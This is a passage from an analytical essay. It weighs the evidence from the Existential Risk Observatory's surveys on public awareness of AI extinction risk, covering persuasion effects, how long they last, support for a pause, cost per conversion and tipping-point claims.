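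They also do not rule out that participants wanted to please the researchers, because the control group saw no headlines and had less reason to guess what the researchers were studying. In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, perhaps because alarming news makes people rate every danger higher. The increase was smaller in the third experiment and was not statistically significant after the correction.

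Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, a common objection to campaigns like the Observatory's. They found no consistent evidence that it does. Every group of participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about threats to humanity.

### A talk at Harvard

A newer study has the same basic design as the Observatory's but reports changes in both directions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience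 asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Of these, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because the median can only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

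The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 7 raised it and one lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised it and 2 lowered it, but these numbers are too small to mean much. If the American public responds similarly, articles will change fewer minds as the risk becomes better known, and the high conversion rates of 2022 and 2023 will be hard to repeat.

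The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate was around 50% before it began, so they were very different from the Observatory's participants. This study also had no control group, and one of the two researchers gave the talk whose effect they were measuring. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel social pressure to give a higher figure, even in an anonymous poll.

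### How long the effect lasts

The Observatory asked its second set of questions in the same session and did not contact participants again, so it relied on other people's research to estimate how much of the effect lasts. *Paper Summary* states that according to previous research "about half of the measured effects tend to persist over time", but does not name that research. By November 2024, Barten was telling funders that about half of the Observatory's own conversions last.

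The source is probably *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 3,571 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, to read one of five opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on subjects such as a flat tax, railway spending and veterans' health care. Compared with the control group, readers moved towards the author's view by between 0.4 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. About half of the effect remained after ten days and, to the researchers' surprise, it had hardly shrunk further by the thirtieth day.

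Coppock and colleagues suggested that an article has two effects. It brings certain considerations to the front of the reader's mind, which wears off within days, and it provides information, which lasts. If so, the Observatory's conversion rate may fade faster than opinions about a flat tax, because the open question measures what comes to mind first. But in 2022 the idea that AI could cause extinction was new to many participants, which is a reason to expect some of the effect to last. The "half" is also half of a difference from a control group, whereas the conversion rate includes chance changes and hints from the form, and there is no reason to expect half of those to last.

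A month is also a short time for a campaign that hopes to change policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed an issue in writing with an AI system or a human persuader. When researchers contacted 2,782 of them again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These experiments tested conversations rather than articles, and measured attitudes rather than what people name unprompted. But if the Observatory's average conversion rate of 40% faded in the same proportion as the AI's effect, about 6 points would remain after most of a year, compared with 20 if "about half" remained.

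## Support for a pause, and awareness as a measure of impact

The Observatory wants more people to know of AI extinction risk because it expects that awareness will lead them to support regulation. It tested this in April 2023, a month after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants in the Observatory's second experiment said whether laboratories should do this, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories were slow to act.

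| Question | Yes, before → after | Maybe, before → after | No, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should laboratories pause? | 24% → 39% | 37% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| Should the government impose a pause? | 22% → 35% | 34% → 34% | 44% → 31% |

The Observatory published the share of participants who answered Yes and the combined share who answered Yes or Maybe, which for the government question was 56% before and 69% after. The other shares can be calculated by subtraction. The Observatory concluded that most participants thought development should "either be halted or considered for a pause", which is true only if Maybe counts as support. An opponent of a pause could instead count Maybe with No, and report that 78% did not back a government pause beforehand and 65% did not afterwards.

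Support rose most after the interviews with Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC. In both groups, 54% then said Yes to a pause by the laboratories. Both professors had just argued for one, so some participants may have been repeating the request. Support fell only after the Fox News item. When a reader asked whether 300 people were enough, the Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. That is fair for the overall rises of 13 and 15 points, but much less so for comparisons between groups of 50.

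Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 (definitely not) to 10 (certain). The mean rose by 1.5 points after the CNN interview and after Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME, by 1.2 after the CNBC interview, and by only 0.3 and 0.1 after the Fox video and article. These ratings measure only turnout, so a high one could come from a reader who found Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown outrageous and was determined to vote against the pause.

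### Support among people who are not aware

Before the April 2023 participants were shown anything, only 12% named AI in answer to the open question, but 22% said Yes to a government pause. Even if everyone who named AI supported a pause, nearly half of the supporters were people the Observatory counts as unaware.

The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged in August 2026 that aware people "and even part of those who are unaware" often support measures such as a government-mandated pause. It gave no figures for the two groups, though the argument for raising awareness depends on the difference between them. If aware people were only slightly more likely to support a pause, doubling awareness would do little to advance regulation. Barten offers the data to anyone interested, so others could check the size of the difference.

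PauseAI cites the Observatory for a rise in American support for a government pause from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches the combined share who answered Yes or Maybe in April 2023. The 66% almost certainly includes Maybe too, since the share answering Yes would otherwise have tripled from 22%, probably within a single year. The 10-point rise, give or take about 8, was therefore in the share of people who did not say No. Some people who answered Maybe could be soft supporters. PauseAI also lists a Sentience Institute survey in which 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

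In the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 post, Barten wrote that a majority was still unlikely for the regulation he most wants, which is aimed specifically at extinction risk rather than, for example, job loss. This is compatible with broad support for a pause, because people can want one for other reasons. By August 2026 he thought higher awareness "seems to result in" a significantly higher chance of regulation, but the only evidence he offered was the remark about aware people favouring a pause.

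SB-1047, the Californian bill that Barten says failed because of low awareness, does not fit that explanation well. The state legislature passed it when only about 15% of Americans named AI as an extinction risk, and it failed only because the governor vetoed it.

### The cost of a conversion

The Observatory first measured its impact by counting Dutch newspaper articles, which showed that it could get into print but not whether anyone changed their mind. The conversion rate was meant to measure that, and by November 2024 Barten was using it to raise money.

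The Observatory then had about five months of funding left. Barten told potential donors that it had published four pieces in TIME and around 20 other items in two years, that between 34% and 50% of readers converted, and that about half of the conversions lasted. He estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two leading pieces and ten supporting ones, though he could not cleanly separate the cost of media work from the rest. He did not say how many people would read them, and the cost of a conversion depends on that:

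cost per lasting conversion = cost / (readers × conversion rate × share that lasts)

Suppose 100,000 people read one of the twelve pieces to the end. At a 40% conversion rate, 40,000 of them convert and 20,000 stay converted, so each lasting conversion costs $1.75. With 10,000 readers, it costs $17.50.

| Full readers (assumed) | At 34% | At 40% | At 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | $2.06 | $1.75 | $1.40 |
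| 10,000 | $20.59 | $17.50 | $14.00 |

The price depends far less on the conversion rate than on the number of readers, which the Observatory's experiments cannot measure. It also depends on how much of the effect lasts. If only 6 of the 40 points remained after most of a year, as the long follow-up of conversations with AI persuaders would suggest, the price would be $5.83 with 100,000 readers and $58.33 with 10,000.

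In a September 2025 comment on Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Barten put the Observatory's total at around 1.8 million conversions, with an average persistent rate of 22%. He also estimated that it had produced 254 minutes of reading per dollar, assuming 57 seconds for a short article and 123 for a long one. If the 1.8 million are lasting conversions, there were about 8 million readers, who spent between 8 and 17 million minutes on the articles. At 254 minutes per dollar, this would have cost between $31,000 and $66,000, or 2 to 4 cents per lasting conversion.

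That is roughly 50 to 100 times cheaper than $1.75, which is hard to believe. Barten warned that his view counts, which come mostly from circulation figures, may be too high. The reading times are also short. At an ordinary speed, 57 seconds is enough for about 230 words, perhaps a quarter of an opinion piece. The 22% comes from people who were paid to read an article and answered questions straight afterwards, so it probably doesn't apply to someone who stops after a few paragraphs.

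Some converts only moved AI up their list, so not all of them "newly connect" AI to extinction, as Barten's appeal put it. The share of respondents who only moved it up cannot exceed the share who were already aware. With 15% aware beforehand, a 40% conversion rate must include at least 25% who added AI to their list. If only those who added AI are counted, a lasting conversion costs up to $2.80 instead of $1.75. The maximum share who only moved AI up was 7% in December 2022 and would be 34% in August 2026, so a 40% conversion rate today could in principle include as few as 6% who newly made the connection.

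### Conversions or viewer-minutes

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a common unit for AI safety work, similar to the years of healthy life that global health charities use. For videos they proposed the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three factors are judgements. Audience is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message compared with a minute by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how far the evaluator agrees with the message. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

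Commenters soon found problems. Michaël Trazzi, who makes some of the videos, used his own figures for costs and viewing time and got 389 for his short clips, compared with Abramovitch and Chen's 18. Abramovitch stood by his higher estimate of the cost. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the longer video gives more minutes. Another reader compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

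Barten would prefer to count conversions per dollar. One advantage is that someone who watches for an hour and learns nothing adds 60 viewer-minutes but no conversion. Counting conversions also avoids grading a message by how much the evaluator likes it. But it gives a senator the same weight as anyone else, and Abramovitch and Chen are surely right that some audiences matter more. Both measures also need a reliable count of readers or viewers. The Observatory's figure of 254 minutes per dollar, which isn't adjusted for quality, is as uncertain as its 1.8 million conversions.

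A more direct measure would be to count the actions people take afterwards. Trazzi gave the example of a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers to write to their political representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. Sending an email takes more effort than writing "AI" on a form, and a politician may notice it.

### Credit for the national rise

National awareness is a poor measure of the Observatory's impact, because the Observatory itself attributes the rise to developments in AI and news coverage of them. Between December 2022 and December 2025, awareness rose by 17 points, or about 45 million American adults. Even if all 1.8 million conversions in Barten's total were lasting, American and new, they would account for 4% of that rise. With a more realistic number of readers, the share would be well below 1%.

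The Observatory could reply that its articles also work indirectly. In 2022 it reported that leading Dutch journalists were becoming interested, that one columnist had already written about the risk, and that the process really worked by informing such people, who then inform others. A count of readers would not include this effect. Such indirect influence is plausible, especially in a small country, but nobody can tell how many of those journalists would have taken up the subject anyway once ChatGPT appeared.

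### Awareness without priority

A LessWrong reader argued in December 2025 that the Observatory had nearly achieved its goal without recognising it. If its aim is to make people aware, the reader wrote, the job is "just about accomplished" when a quarter of the American public list AI in their top three. Barten had written in the post that "We're not there yet", because there was not yet a majority for regulation. Both can be right, since they have different goals in mind. Awareness of 24% is high for a danger that few people took seriously three years earlier, but Barten's 2022 plan required half the population to be convinced, and the open question does not measure whether people are convinced.

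Awareness does not measure priority either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions decide the policy, and that in the United States this currently favours the technology companies. On that view, a voter who can name AI as an extinction risk but votes on the cost of living has little influence on AI policy.

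To find out what would move people, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This forced respondents to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they could have called them all important. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

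The theme of jobs did best, children did almost as well, and existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and only reached fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

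Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the scores for individual messages should be fairly precise, but only three messages represented each theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. A better sentence about extinction might similarly have scored higher, although the gap to close was large. The test also compares single sentences, while the Observatory uses whole articles and interviews. Support for a government pause rose by 13 points after those, so material about extinction can apparently change people's views, even if material about jobs might change them more. A direct comparison would show each kind of material to a separate group and then ask everyone about a pause.

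The disagreement is partly about what kind of regulation would help. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that people who mobilise over jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Barten's distinction between regulation for job loss and regulation for extinction risk suggests a reason to doubt this, since a law that protects office workers or keeps chatbots away from teenagers can leave the training of more powerful models untouched. A pause, however, would have the same effect whatever people's reasons for wanting it.

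*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also cites the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey for its claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years despite more talk of extinction. But Trippenbach and Scala work at Seismic, and their paper cites the foundation's 2025 survey as evidence that such concern is steady at around 60%. The fall may well result from comparing two different questions, and it is not a good reason to think that warnings about extinction backfire.

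### The hope of a tipping point

In a comment on Elsey and Moss's British survey, Barten wondered whether awareness of AI extinction risk would reach a tipping point, which he said the literature on other subjects places between 10% and 25%. If so, a campaign would not have to persuade half the population directly. He named no studies, but two well-known ones match the ends of his range.

The 10% probably comes from Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. They simulated a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At every step a random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. If the listener already holds it, both drop any other opinion; if not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except for a committed fraction p, who always voice A and never change. The time T until all N people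 hold only A depends on p:

- below about 9.8%, T grows like e^(αN), where α is a positive number that shrinks as p nears the threshold
- above about 9.8%, T grows like ln N

In a large population, the first time is practically infinite and the second is short. Just below the threshold, about 65% of people still hold only B. A is bound to win eventually in this model because all the committed people support it, whereas real debates about AI have committed people on both sides.

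*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found the 25% in an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups. Members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, and every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five with 25% to 31%, most of the other members switched, and in one case a single extra confederate was enough to change the result.

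Barten's range therefore combines two conflicting answers. Centola and colleagues write that their results are inconsistent with models that predict a 10% threshold, and that they do not expect 25% to be universal either.

Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, criticised activists for relying on the experiment. Rufus Pollock's *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* quotes his main objections, which are that people don't care what a stranger's face is called, that participants earned money for agreeing, and that people in real life learn from families, groups and media as well as in pairs. Özden also cites research that puts the threshold at 50% to 65% even for something as minor as choosing a reusable mug over a disposable cup.

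More basically, the Observatory's figures don't show whether respondents resemble the minority in both studies, who promote one position at every meeting and never give it up. Someone who writes "AI" in third place on a survey form may never mention it to anyone, and may write something else next month. There is also no reward for agreeing about extinction risk. Colleagues need a shared name for the things they work on, but they can disagree about human extinction for years and still work together.

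The American series does not settle the question. Awareness passed 10% by April 2023 and then rose by only 3 points in a year, which is no sign of a threshold at 10%. The jump from 24% to 34% in 2026 is consistent with a tipping point at 25%, but the events of that summer explain it at least as well. The relevant minority is in any case much smaller than 34%. In the 2026 poll that Jain reported, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and only some of them can have been thinking of extinction.
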